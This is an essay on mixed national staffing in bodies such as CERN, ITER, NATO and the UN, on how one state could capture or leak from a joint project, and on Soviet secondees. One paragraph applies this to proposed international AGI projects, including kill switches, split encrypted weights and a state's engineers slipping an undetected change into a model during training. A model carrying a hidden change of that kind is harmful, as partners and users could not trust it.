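# Multinational staffing and divided loyalties in international science and defense bodies

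## What mixed staffing is and how one state could capture a joint project

Mixed staffing is the practice of filling the posts of an international body with people from several of its member states. Examples include the United Nations, NATO, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France. Governments like mixed staffing because they want jobs and skills in return for what they pay in, and because some projects need more specialists than any one country has. A body staffed entirely from one country would also look to the others like that country's own agency.

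Designers of bodies that handle something dangerous have often also justified mixed staffing by arguing that no single country can take over a project whose staff come from many. The claim is plausible, and governments have spent money on it. But it covers several dangers, and a mixed staff helps against some far more than others.

In 1960 Robert Bowie, a Harvard professor who had headed the US State Department's policy planning staff, proposed a seaborne nuclear missile force that the NATO allies would pay for, own and control together. Each crew would include sailors of different nations. In a 1991 foreword to his report, *The North Atlantic Nations* (Bowie 1960), he recalled that the mixed crews and the basing at sea were meant to "assure joint control" and "prevent national withdrawal of components". President Eisenhower liked the idea and spoke to NATO's secretary general of a sort of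 Foreign Legion loyal to the alliance.

Three years later Bundy (1963), in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253*, passed on President Kennedy's request for a study of an experimental ship with a mixed crew. The US Navy then ran a trial on a destroyer, the USS Claude V. Ricketts, from June 1964 to the end of 1965, with sailors from seven countries. The trial went well and showed that a mixed crew could run a warship. But President Johnson dropped the missile force, so nobody found out whether such a crew would have stopped a government that wanted the missiles for itself.

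These bodies are joint projects, which several states fund and govern together to build or run something that none of them wholly owns. Capture means that one member state gains control of a joint project's decisions, product or site against the agreed rules. A state that outvotes its partners under those rules has not captured the project. A staff member's home state is their state of nationality, and the host state is the one where the project is located.

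### Delegates, staff and officers

Two people of the same nationality can work at the same international body but owe their duty to different parties, and at CERN the distinction is sharp. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) allows each member state up to two delegates and one vote on CERN's governing Council. This national delegation openly speaks for its government, as everyone expects.

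The responsibilities of CERN's staff are "exclusively international in character". Staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and the member states agree not to influence them. A French engineer on CERN's payroll works for CERN, unlike the French delegate, who works for France. The Council appoints the Director-General by a two-thirds majority of all the member states, and the Director-General attends its meetings without a vote. CERN classes visiting scientists as associated rather than employed personnel, but the Director-General has authority over them while they work at the laboratory.

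ITER's rule on instructions is the same, almost word for word, but its structure is more complicated. Its founding agreement, printed with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), gives each member up to four representatives on the Council. The Council must be unanimous to choose the Director-General, set the total budget and settle the main management structure. On most other questions, members seek consensus and, if that fails, hold a vote weighted to reflect their contributions.

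ITER's staff includes direct employees and secondees. A secondee is someone a government lends to an international body; the government remains their employer and can recall them. A career official works for the international body and has no post at home to return to. ITER bans both secondees and direct employees from taking instructions from governments, although a secondee's next job is with the government whose instructions they must refuse. The ITER agreement lists secondees as contributions in kind, along with components and materials.

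Each ITER member also has a Domestic Agency, its own legal body through which it normally delivers its share of the machine. The people in a Domestic Agency legitimately work for their own member and are neither delegates nor ITER staff, but they supply parts on which the whole reactor depends. A member can therefore lawfully influence ITER through both its Council vote and the hardware it supplies, without approaching anyone on the staff.

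The national delegations at NATO's headquarters in Brussels work alongside two international staffs. NATO's *International Staff* (2024) describes about 1,000 civilians who support the delegations. Some are recruited directly by NATO and others are seconded by governments, but all owe allegiance to NATO during their appointment. NATO's *International Military Staff* (2024) describes about 500 more people, military and civilian, who serve the committee on which each country's Military Representative sits.

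NATO's military commands use another arrangement, the integrated staff, in which officers of several nations work under one commander, who is a foreigner to most of them. Each officer takes daily orders from that commander but remains a member of their own country's armed forces, which will decide their next posting. The officer is therefore neither a delegate nor an independent official like those at CERN.

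### Five routes to capture

Votes and vetoes settle what a joint project may lawfully do, but the staff become important when a government tries to act without that approval. The UK government's *Atlantic Nuclear Force Her Majesty's Government Proposal* (1964) set out a shared NATO nuclear force in which national representatives, acting on their governments' instructions, would decide whether to release the weapons. The United States and Britain would each have a veto. Britain accepted a mixed-manned component because it saw no other way for non-nuclear states to share in owning and manning the weapons without spreading them. The crews would have had no say in the decision to fire, so their nationality would have mattered only if somebody had tried to use or remove the weapons without that decision.

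A government that wanted to capture a joint project could instruct its nationals on the staff, get them into decision-making posts, withdraw them, have the product secretly altered or, if it is the host, seize the site.

Of the ways a state could capture a joint project, instructing its nationals on the staff is the easiest, and the one that the founding treaties forbid outright. The ban is hard to enforce because an instruction can be given by phone. *The international civil service*, a Leiden doctoral thesis (Tavadian, 2024), lists both secondment and interference in personnel management among the practices by which states erode the independence of international staffs. One obedient official in an ordinary post can do little more than pass on information, delay a file or slant a draft, and colleagues from other countries may notice the slant if the draft goes to them. Mixed staffing then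 works as its advocates hope, provided that each unit is mixed, since an organisation can employ forty nationalities and still have a draft written entirely by people from one country.

A state can control a joint project by getting its nationals into the posts that make the decisions, however few of the staff it supplies. The crew of the Ricketts is a good example. *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, an account on a site for the ship's veterans, reports a policy that no nation should supply more than 40 percent of any department, but also that the captain and the executive officer, the second in command, were both American. Holding those two posts gives a country more control over a warship than any share of the crew below them.

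ITER's rules have a similar gap. The agreement requires an "adequate distribution of posts" in relation to members' contributions, which is a rule about how many posts each member gets. Any member can block a candidate for Director-General, but other senior appointments are not on the list of decisions that need unanimity. If consensus on them fails, they go to a weighted vote, where the larger contributors count for more. A staffing plan is best judged first by who can give orders, approve changes and admit people to the site, and only then by how many staff come from each country.

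Bowie and Eisenhower worried most about withdrawal. A government can order home a submarine it has assigned to an alliance, but not a vessel on which its sailors make up a third of the crew. This is the strongest argument for mixed manning. Each participant still has some leverage, though it is smaller. If all the missile technicians come from one country, that country can disable the ship by recalling them, and a government whose specialists nobody can replace may get its way on other decisions by threatening a recall. A recall without any such aim damages the project but does not capture it. Capping each country's share of every department, as on the Ricketts, limits the threat, and so does training understudies from other countries. Treaty terms on leaving help less. ITER members other than the host may give notice only after ten years and still owe their contribution to construction,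 but these terms bind governments and their money, and a secondee can be gone much sooner.

One state can also secretly alter the product while the project runs normally and every partner continues to rely on it. The alteration might be a component with a flaw that only its maker knows how to trigger, or software that secretly sends data to that state. ITER depends on parts from its members' Domestic Agencies, and its Director-General has a duty to ensure their quality and fitness. Ordinary acceptance tests check whether parts meet the specification, so they may miss a deliberate change. Foreign colleagues protect against this only if they examine the work and know enough to understand it. This route may need the fewest people of the five, perhaps a single engineer where nobody checks.

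Mixed staffing protects a joint project least against seizure by the host state. Bowie's report favoured submarines partly because they would be "more secure against seizure by national forces in peace-time". A laboratory or reactor is fixed in place, and the host controls the roads, the power supply and the police. The host can also interfere less openly. Tavadian lists refusing immigration papers among the ways states restrict whom an international body can recruit.

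The ITER agreement gives the host a special position. ITER must observe French law on nuclear safety, licensing and protection from acts of malevolence, and Council decisions on these matters need the agreement of Euratom, the European atomic energy body that is the formal host party. The host party has no right to withdraw, and when the experiments end, France receives the facilities for decommissioning. These terms do not amount to capture, but they would give a host that attempted it an advantage. Foreign staff could make a seizure public, and they could make the project less useful to the host by refusing to work and taking their knowledge home, but they could not keep control of the building.

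### Why a leak is a different harm

A leak occurs when knowledge or material leaves the project without permission, whether it goes to a member state, an outside rival, a company or the public. After a leak, the Council still meets, the rules still apply and every member keeps its vote, but the members no longer control who else has what they built.

Capture also usually requires more people than a leak. Several must act together over a sustained period, some giving orders, some carrying them out, and others keeping objecting colleagues away from the controls. Any of them may refuse or talk, and the rest of the staff can see that something is wrong and may have time to resist. A leak requires one person with access, who may need only an evening, and nobody can take the information back afterwards. Adding a nationality to the staff therefore adds people whom a would-be captor must recruit,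 deceive or shut out, but it also adds a home state that may pressure one of its nationals for secrets.

The usual defences against leaks are vetting, which checks a person's background before granting official access (a clearance), and compartments, which limit parts of the project's information to named people who need them for their work. US law also has a "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as sending it to that person's country. These measures can make it easier for one state to capture a project, because when a compartment admits only that state's nationals, no foreign colleague can notice what the state is doing there.

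CERN's long record is evidence about running a mixed staff, but hardly any about keeping secrets with one. CERN has little to leak, because its convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. ITER is somewhat closer to the hard cases, since its members must keep its technology out of weapons and need not transfer anything their export laws forbid.

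Several writers have proposed joint projects to build advanced AI, where both harms would be severe. None exists among rival powers. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, outlines a "CERN for AI" and grants that the idea has a low "policy readiness level". Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding states under American leadership, with China encouraged to join. The project would produce model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copied them would have the model. Brundage would divide up the technical secrets so that one leaker could reveal only some of them, and Forethought concedes that more participants could make security harder. To guard against a takeover by the United States as host, Forethought would give all the founding states access to kill switches in the data centres and split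 the encrypted weights among them. These measures protect the machines and the finished model, but they would not reveal a change that one state's engineers had slipped in during training. To detect that, the other members would need people of their own who could read the work.

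## Choosing the contract: career officials, people on loan, and the Soviet bloc at the UN and IAEA

A foreign colleague who can read a joint project's work protects it only if they answer to the project. That depends largely on the contract, which determines who renews the job, who pays for it and who offers the next one. Since its early years, the United Nations has employed both career officials and staff on loan under a single rule about loyalty. For decades, the Soviet Union filled UN posts with people who remained under orders from Moscow.

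Article 100 of the UN Charter bars UN staff from taking instructions from governments and bars governments from trying to influence them. CERN's later convention sets the same ban. Everyone who joins the Secretariat, the UN's administrative staff, also takes an oath to act only in the UN's interests and to accept no outside instructions.

In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture at Oxford, UN Secretary-General Hammarskjöld (1961) traced the rule that international officials work only for their organization to the League of Nations. The League's first staffing plan called for nine national secretaries, each with assistants from his own country. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, instead recruited officials who would work for the League alone, and the UN's founders kept his model. In 1945 most of them rejected a proposal to make appointments depend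 on the consent of the candidate's government. Their Preparatory Commission also doubted that people on loan from national administrations "and dependent upon them for their future" could fully put the international interest first.

### How Moscow kept its staff under orders

Arkady Shevchenko, the senior Soviet official at the UN from 1973 until he defected in 1978, wrote in a memoir that every Soviet national who took the UN oath had to commit perjury. *Spying at the U.N.* (Sciolino, 1985) reported that he said candidates first promised the Soviet government to use the job in Soviet interests.

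The most detailed account of the system is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), which US intelligence agencies wrote for the senators. The agencies were describing a rival's operation and gave few sources, so the report is best read as an argument against the Soviets. The headcounts are less open to dispute. In 1984 the UN and its related bodies employed 773 Soviets, of whom 469 worked for the UN itself and 69 for the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna.

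Soviet control over candidates for UN jobs began before they left Moscow. Soviet citizens did not apply themselves. The Foreign Ministry, the KGB (the security service), the GRU (military intelligence) and other ministries nominated them, and over the years some ministries came to regard particular UN jobs as their own. The KGB investigated the nominees and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them. The nomination for the top Soviet post, an Under-Secretary-General, went to the Politburo. The UN's information office in Moscow, which the committee said the KGB staffed and ran, did the paperwork. When the candidate was an intelligence officer, the forms gave an invented career.

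Soviet staff at the UN were almost always on short loans. Lichenstein (1986), in *By Breaking the Rules, Moscow Keeps a Tight Grip on the U.N*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found that 442 of 446 Soviet staff were on fixed terms in September 1985. (He gives this as 96.8 percent, but it is 99.) About 30 percent of the whole Secretariat and 19.5 percent of American professional staff were on fixed terms. *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* (1976), a law journal article, records only one Soviet national on a permanent appointment.

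Short terms let Moscow rotate officials between international organisations and related desks in Soviet ministries, so it kept their expertise and could replace any of them. A 1980 General Assembly resolution declared that no post was reserved for any one state, but it helped Moscow by asking the Secretary-General to keep letting countries that relied on fixed-term staff replace a departing official with a compatriot if their representation would otherwise suffer. Lichenstein argues that the Soviet Union kept its staff numbers near the bottom of its national quota so that it could always claim this exception.

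A Soviet official arriving in New York, Geneva or Vienna checked in with the Soviet mission, the government's diplomatic office there, before reporting for work at the UN. The mission reviewed the official's UN work and wrote the appraisal that mattered for their career, and the party secretary and a KGB security officer added comments. Officials also wrote a yearly report estimating how valuable their UN post was to the Soviet operation. They had to report every contact with a foreigner on a form, and the committee says they avoided meeting Western friends in UN coffee shops so they wouldn't have to fill it in. In *Moscow's U.N. Outpost* (1983), another Heritage paper, a former Soviet UN employee said that anyone who disobeyed the mission was "a dead man", while neglecting Secretariat work brought at most a reprimand from the Secretary-General.

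Soviet employees also handed their whole UN salary to a finance clerk at the mission, who paid them back what a mission employee of the same rank earned, plus 10 percent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence estimated that the mission kept about $20 million a year, or roughly $26,000 for each of the 773. According to the committee, the practice began in the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that young diplomats in international organisations earned three times his pay and were buying Western cars. Good international salaries are supposed to make officials independent of their governments, and the handover defeated that purpose. It also meant that the other members, whose contributions covered 90 percent of these salaries, were paying for Soviet diplomacy.

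Most of the benefits the committee says Moscow got from this were advance notice and slanted documents. Staff in Conference Services gave Soviet diplomats early copies of the speeches that delegations had supplied for the interpreters. In 1968 a Soviet assistant to the Secretary-General put the United States at a disadvantage on the speakers' list for a debate about China's seat. *Moscow's U.N. Outpost* recounts a more serious charge by two American economists, who said that Stanislav Menshikov, a Soviet assistant director in the Secretariat, had altered the statistics in their study of the world economy to make growth under a new economic order look higher.

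None of this gave the Soviet bloc control of the UN, because the Secretariat does not make the UN's main decisions. It came closest in the Geneva personnel office, which a Soviet official, Gely Dneprovsky, headed from 1978 to 1983. According to the committee, he used his power to hire temporary staff without New York's approval, put Soviets and their allies into key posts, and left them to apply later as internal candidates. A joint project that accepts secondees would do well to keep them out of its hiring office.

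### How many were intelligence officers

The published estimates run from a quarter to a half, but they do not all count the same people.

| Who gave the estimate | Whom it covers | Share | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | Soviets in the UN Secretariat | about a quarter | US intelligence agencies, no method stated |
| FBI, in *Moscow's U.N. Outpost* | Soviet UN employees | about 30 percent | FBI monitoring in New York; described as conservative |
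| Shevchenko, in *Moscow's U.N. Outpost* | all communist-bloc nationals in the Secretariat | over a third | his own knowledge up to 1978 |
| Lichenstein | Soviet-bloc staff | 35 to 50 percent | no source given |

Shevchenko had the best inside knowledge, but it was five years old by the time Heritage published his figure. The FBI and the agencies behind the Senate document had files, but outsiders could not check them. Lichenstein's upper figure has no supporting evidence that a reader can examine. A quarter to a third is therefore the highest estimate the evidence supports.

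The committee says every Soviet in the UN system had to help the KGB when asked, so the exact share who were intelligence officers matters less than it seems. If the committee is right, a translator with no intelligence rank could do as much damage as an officer, and vetting that caught only officers would have missed most of the risk.

### The same contracts at the IAEA

The 69 Soviets at the IAEA worked under the same arrangements. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says the Soviets began using the UN system to collect scientific information in the agency's first years, in the late 1950s. Posts in its libraries and research offices gave Soviet staff access to Western equipment, publications, software and databases. The committee calls this access legitimate. Spreading civilian nuclear knowledge is part of the IAEA's job, so much of what the committee describes was a member state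 making thorough use of the agency's services. The committee adds that the agency sponsored seminars in the Soviet Union, where intelligence officers could approach the foreign guests.

The committee also grants that the Soviet Union and the West had a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together, and it gave the IAEA the task of inspecting states that renounced the bomb. The committee lists episodes of obstruction or manipulation in New York, Geneva and Paris, but no case of a Soviet official in Vienna spoiling an inspection or shielding a country from one. Such a hostile committee had every reason to include a case like that, so its absence is modest evidence that the agency's central work went on with seconded Soviets on its staff. However, the committee was looking mainly for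 espionage and may not have asked about interference with inspections.

A government has little reason to turn the staff it lends against work it wants done. Lending staff works less well when governments disagree about the work, or when one of them can gain more by using the knowledge outside the project.

### A secondee who wanted to stay

The UN's lawyers had to decide what it meant to be on loan when Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official, broke with his government. He had joined the Russian translation service in 1977 on a five-year appointment and moved to a programme planning office in 1981. At the end of 1982 the UN extended his contract by one year, with a letter stating that he was on secondment from the Soviet government.

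On 8 February 1983 Yakimetz's superior told him that he intended to request a further extension of Yakimetz's contract. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the day after that he resigned from his Soviet government positions. In October he asked the UN for another extension "or even better a career appointment". In November the administration told him that his contract would end on 26 December. He cited an Assembly resolution under which staff with five years of good service should receive "every reasonable consideration" for a career post.

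The International Court of Justice's *The Court gives its Advisory Opinion on an Application for Review* (1987) recounts the dispute over extending Yakimetz's contract. In January 1984 the *New York Times* quoted the Secretary-General's executive assistant as saying that an extension needed Soviet consent, which the Soviets had refused. A senior UN administrator then wrote to the newspaper that a person on loan goes back unless the lending government agrees otherwise. Yakimetz took his case to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which heard staff disputes, and lost. The Tribunal held that renewing a secondment, or loan, required the government's consent. It accepted that no law barred the Secretary-General from offering Yakimetz a career post, but found that the Secretary-General had given the matter reasonable consideration, although he had never explicitly said so.

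In 1987 the International Court of Justice held by eleven votes to three that the Tribunal had made no error of law about the Charter. The Court had declined to retry the case, so the vote was not a finding that the UN had treated him well. The American judge Schwebel, one of the three dissenters, called the Tribunal's reasoning on the legal obstacle obscure (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*).

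In an earlier case, the UN extended the contract of a Czechoslovak official named Levcik by a few months against his government's wishes. But the personnel director assured Prague that the step was exceptional and that "close consultation" remained the rule, according to *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat*. The article also reports that the Secretariat did not seriously consider East Europeans living abroad unless their governments put them forward. In 1990 three Chinese translators whom the UN had treated as secondees won their case because the Tribunal found that they had not been validly seconded, and they later received career appointments.

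These cases show how much power a lending government has when nobody has limited it in advance. The UN could have kept Yakimetz, as his superior wanted, and the official who asked Moscow's permission was not legally required to do so. A joint project's loan agreement can limit that power by stating that a secondee may apply for a career post and that the lending government has no say in the decision. Some governments would then lend fewer people, or only people they trusted not to apply. But officials who know they can apply for a career post have less to fear from refusing an improper order.

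### American loyalty checks and other countries' loans

The United States, like the Soviet Union, pressed its claims on UN staff, and as the host state it caused the most open conflict. In the autumn of 1952 a federal grand jury in New York and a Senate subcommittee questioned American employees of the UN about Communist ties and espionage. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination. Three lawyers consulted by Secretary-General Trygve Lie advised him to dismiss staff who refused, and said the host country could insist on the removal of people it thought disloyal. Lie announced in December that he would follow their opinion. In January 1953 President Truman ordered investigations of Americans working at the UN.

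In *U.N. Judgment Day*, a pamphlet written in anger at the outcome, Widener reports that twenty-one dismissed Americans appealed and that the Administrative Tribunal found for eleven of them in September 1953. It ordered the UN to reinstate four with back pay and awarded the other seven between $6,000 and $40,000 each. According to Widener, the eleven won because they held permanent appointments, while the other ten had temporary ones that the Secretary-General could end at his discretion. The General Assembly hesitated to pay, and the International Court of Justice told it in 1954 that it had no right to refuse.

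Hammarskjöld, who succeeded Lie in 1953, later said that the charges concerned few people and rested largely on inference. He argued that dismissing someone on a government's suspicion, without seeing the evidence, would amount to taking instructions from that government. Washington accepted this insofar as it held hearings and sent him information, and he kept the final decision. The checks continued, and *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* notes that a presidential order of December 1975 simplified the procedure without ending it.

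The United States controlled its nationals on international staffs less than the Soviet Union did. It investigated them and tried to have some removed, but nobody has shown that it reviewed their daily work or took their pay. Both governments treated these officials as still answerable to their home country, and permanent contracts stood in the way. Moscow avoided that obstacle by hardly ever letting its nationals have permanent contracts.

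Loans were also common elsewhere. According to a 1984 UN document cited by Sciolino, civil servants from more than 70 countries were on loan. West Germany and Japan broke a UN rule against outside pay by topping up the salaries of the people they lent, saying that their nationals would otherwise lose money by living in New York. Sciolino reports no evidence that these officials worked for their governments on UN time. One Western ambassador told her that it was wrong for countries to try to place their own nationals "but everybody does it", and thought it natural for them to report back.

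American civil servants could recover earnings they had lost by working for an international body only after they left it and returned to government. This was safer than paying them while they held the UN job, but it still rewarded going home, so it would not suit a project that hoped to keep its people.

### Khrushchev, Hammarskjöld and the neutral official

In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, angry at the UN's conduct in the Congo, demanded that three people replace the single Secretary-General, one each for the Western, communist and neutral states. The following year he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Lippmann took this to mean that Moscow did not believe an international official could be impartial. On that view, the Soviet Union was only being honest about its officials' loyalties when it seconded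 them, and a fair secretariat would consist of national representatives who watched one another.

Hammarskjöld answered in his Oxford lecture, and more pointedly at a press conference two weeks later. He conceded that in a deep sense nobody is neutral, because anyone worth anything has ideals, but said a person with integrity can still act neutrally. A judge with strong opinions may apply a law they disagree with. In the closing passage of the lecture, reprinted in UNSSC's *100 years of International civil service*, he said that if respect for law and truth brings an official into conflict with some interest, the conflict is a sign of neutrality.

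He still welcomed a reasonable number of secondees for short tasks that needed diplomatic or technical experience, but advised against giving them work in which their nationality would cause embarrassment. He thought problems would arise if short-term officials made up a large part of the Secretariat, "say, in excess of one-third". He gave no calculation for this figure, so it is best treated as an experienced administrator's judgment.

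Khrushchev's claim conflicts with his own government's practice. If the Soviet government had believed that its nationals would always serve it, whoever employed them, it would not have needed mission appraisals, contact reports and security officers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says that before 1954 the Soviet government sent few people to the UN, partly because it feared that the status of international civil servant would lead them to defect. Shevchenko and Yakimetz later did defect, but both went over to the other side in the Cold War. Their cases show that officials can stop being loyal to their home state, but not that they become neutral when they do.

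Evidence from before the Cold War bears more directly on contracts. *The Determinants of 'International Men'* (Kim and Gray, 2025) is a study of staff at the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization (ILO) at the start of the Second World War. In September 1939 League officials could leave with full benefits or stay. Kim and Gray counted people as having stayed if they received the indemnity that both bodies paid when they cut their staff in mid-1940. After allowing for sex, age, nationality and other factors, they found that people who had once worked for their home government were about 9 percentage points less likely to have stayed at the League and 28 points less likely at the ILO. Longer-serving staff were more likely to have stayed at the ILO, but length of service made no clear difference at the League.

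These results are preliminary, and the ILO analysis covers only 58 people. Opportunity mattered as well as loyalty, since Swiss staff, who were already at home in Geneva, were much more likely to stay. Leaving a collapsing organisation is also different from slanting a report for one's government. Still, the pattern fits the 1945 warning about people who depend on national administrations. It supports Hammarskjöld over Khrushchev on whether officials differ, but it also supports Khrushchev's suspicion of those with strong ties to a government.

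Hammarskjöld's answer relies on an official's integrity, which is a problem for anyone designing a joint project because the other members cannot see it. What they can see is who signs the official's appraisal, pays the salary and decides on renewal. In 1986 one of his successors, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, told the General Assembly's budget committee that independence did not necessarily depend on a permanent post. According to the United Nations summary of his statement, it depended on officials being responsible only to the Secretary-General and knowing that he could protect them from interference, prosecution or worse. By that standard, the Soviet secondees were not independent because another authority directed them, partly through their fixed terms.

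### What happened to officials who served their governments

The UN had the power to punish breaches of Article 100 but used it sparingly. In one 1980s case, a staff member passed colleagues an unofficial draft of a government's proposal without saying where it came from or asking his superiors. The Secretary-General issued a written censure, the mildest penalty available, and the Tribunal upheld it. In 1987, when hundreds of Soviet staff were handing their salaries to their missions, the UN's legal counsel advised that a staff member could not accept the French Légion d'honneur until he had left the organisation.

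Soviet officials usually left when the United States complained about them. Kirill Chekotillo, whom the committee identifies as a GRU officer, worked for the Soviet Under-Secretary-General and toured American research institutes posing as a German working on law of the sea. He resigned and returned to Moscow after Washington told the Secretary-General about him. The committee says that Pérez de Cuéllar blocked some Soviet appointments but needed Soviet support for his diplomacy. Any head of a joint project who must discipline a powerful member's nationals faces a similar difficulty.

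The problem continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and it no longer depends on hidden instructions. Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat, ran the UN's department of economic and social affairs from 2012 to 2017. In 2018 he told an audience on Chinese state television that a Chinese national at the UN must defend China's interests where its sovereignty and security were at stake. He also described having UN security officers remove Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist, from a UN forum in 2017. He had left the UN by the time of the broadcast, so the Secretary-General had no contract to end. His next post after the UN was as the Chinese government's special representative for European affairs.

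## Commanding officers who answer to two chains: NATO's integrated staffs

The UN forbids its officials to serve their home states, though several governments got round the ban. NATO's military commands have no such ban, and nobody expects an officer posted to one to give up loyalty to the army at home. NATO instead protects its common work by requiring every member's consent for its main decisions, so an officer who favours one country cannot commit the others. Its commanders also control only the forces that governments have lent them, and those governments can openly restrict what those forces do.

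### The staffs and their size

The civilian International Staff in Brussels, whose members owe allegiance to NATO, comes closest to the UN model. The Secretary General approves every appointment, including those of people on loan from governments. *The Future of NATO* (Dembinski and Spanger, 2025) cites a NATO figure of 1,352 staff for 2023, well above the roughly 1,000 that NATO gave in 2024. According to *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (NATO, 2026), the member states authorised another 107 civilian posts in 2025, and the staff now works in six core divisions.

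Allied governments second all the officers of the International Military Staff. The Military Committee, made up of the members' chiefs of defence, elects the staff's director general for a three-year term. Lieutenant General Remigijus Baltrėnas of Lithuania has held the post since July 2025.

The integrated staffs proper work in the NATO Command Structure, a set of permanent headquarters under two strategic commanders. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) runs all operations from SHAPE, a headquarters near Mons, Belgium. The other, a French admiral in Norfolk, Virginia, oversees doctrine and future capabilities. SACEUR oversees three Joint Force Commands, which would each run a campaign in one region, and separate commands for land, air and sea.

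Published totals for these headquarters are hard to reconcile. NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)* estimates that a reform completed in 2012 cut the staff from 13,000 to 8,800. Dembinski and Spanger give 7,000 civilian and military posts for 2023. The annual report mentions 12,500 personnel across the military commands, but that figure covers the people whose computer work moved to a cloud system in 2025, a looser category than established posts, so 7,000 is the better guide to the size of the permanent staff.

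### What a state lends and what it keeps

The headquarters are permanent. Most of the forces they would command in a war, however, stay under national command until a government transfers them, according to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS. This step is called transfer of authority, and the rules for it can vary from country to country, according to NATO's *Military organisation and structures*.

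NATO commanders receive less authority than the word "command" suggests. What NATO calls full command covers every aspect of operations and administration and exists only inside a national service, so no NATO commander has it over another country's troops. Governments usually delegate either operational command or operational control. A general with operational command may give units missions, move them and reassign them. Operational control only lets the general direct units for particular tasks, usually limited by function, time or place, and does not allow the general to break a unit up and use its parts separately. A Polish general with operational control of an Italian battalion could order it to hold a bridge for a month, but could not send its engineers to work somewhere else.

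The home state controls its officers' discipline, promotion and pay, and can recall them. A NATO commander who finds a foreign officer incompetent or disobedient can complain to the officer's government and ask for a replacement, but cannot court-martial the officer or block a promotion. Governments also set limits, called caveats, on how their troops may be used, such as confining them to one region or forbidding them to fight at night. In many operations each contingent has a senior national officer who can refuse a task on the government's behalf, a power known as the red card.

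Governments sometimes delegate authority to a NATO commander before a crisis. A plan for deterring Russia that the allies adopted in 2020 put the NATO Response Force, then about 40,000 strong, directly under SACEUR. Dembinski and Spanger say SACEUR could mobilise parts of it in a crisis without explicit authorisation from the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit. Governments accepted this because a surprise attack might leave no time for 30 or so capitals to agree. Designers of other joint projects can learn from how the members delegated in advance the decision that had to be made quickly and kept the rest for themselves.

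An officer on an integrated staff is in much the same position as a battalion lent to NATO by its country. An officer who learns that a plan would put compatriots at risk will probably tell their country's representative. NATO's arrangements allow for this, since any government that dislikes a plan can object to it in the Military Committee or the Council.

### Why the top commander is American

Every SACEUR has been an American officer, starting with Dwight Eisenhower. The North Atlantic Treaty does not require this, and NATO calls it a tradition. Since 1952, when General Matthew Ridgway held the post, SACEUR has also headed the US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region.

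In *Rebalancing NATO's Command*, Ruiz Palmer and Simón (2026) attribute SACEUR's double post to three American responsibilities: controlling US nuclear weapons, honouring the promise to use them in the allies' defence, and reinforcing Europe in a war. Only the US president can release American nuclear weapons, and the order passes through an American chain of command. A Belgian or British SACEUR would be outside that chain and have to ask an American colleague what was available. Because one officer holds both posts, the person who plans Europe's defence also commands the first American troops to arrive.

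The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) answers to two chains of command. The commander is responsible to NATO's Military Committee and, above it, the Council, but also to the American president. Ellison (2022), in *The Screenwriter's Guide to NATO Civil-Military Relations*, writes of commanders with "equal loyalties" to the two authorities, although the president, unlike the Council, can end an American general's career.

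The United States permanently holds the most powerful post on NATO's staff, Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). This is less alarming than it sounds, because an American president who wanted to act in Europe without the allies would not need NATO's staff. The same general could give the orders as commander of US forces. SACEUR also cannot use the French or German army unless the French or German government has transferred it to NATO command. American influence shows more in the drafting of plans and policy. Ellison quotes an internal SHAPE history on the 1957 political directive, which set SACEUR's guidance. General Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, and his staff followed the drafting informally and intervened to head off political decisions that might "limit severely the military commander's authority".

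On 6 February 2026, the allies agreed to redistribute the posts below SACEUR so that Europeans would lead all three Joint Force Commands (NATO, 2026). Britain takes over Norfolk and Italy takes over Naples, both from the United States, while Germany and Poland share Brunssum in the Netherlands. The first handover followed at Norfolk, where General Nick Perry succeeded a US admiral on 24 September and became the command's first British commander (NATO, 2026).

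The United States gave up two regional commands and gained the maritime command, which had been British. It already led the land and air commands, and all three report directly to SACEUR. Ruiz Palmer and Simón argue that the 2012 reform left the Joint Force Commands without air, land and sea commands of their own, and so unable to lead a large regional battle. If that is still largely true, European generals will be responsible for the campaigns while Americans direct much of what the campaigns need. ICDS similarly questions whether the European-led commands have the staff, authority and access to capabilities that their job requires, which a count of four-star posts would not show.

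The United States has kept NATO's top military post, Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), though perhaps not permanently. The Washington Examiner's *NATO reshuffles top leadership spots but US retains top military post* describes the deal, which came three months after the US ambassador to NATO spoke of hoping to see a German SACEUR one day.

### France leaves in 1966

In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle told President Johnson that France would withdraw from NATO's integrated commands and wanted foreign headquarters and bases off French soil. French officers left the staffs on 1 July. The allies had until 1 April 1967 to leave, and SHAPE moved from Rocquencourt, near Paris, to Mons. France stayed in the alliance and kept its seat on the Council.

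France was both a member and the host, and its role as host caused most of the trouble. Other countries could fill the posts that French officers left, but the supreme headquarters and its communications had to be rebuilt in another country within a year. The commands survived because the allies still wanted them and Belgium was willing to host them. The Military Committee also reorganised its staff that year, and NATO (2026) dates the origins of the International Military Staff to a decision of 10 November 1966.

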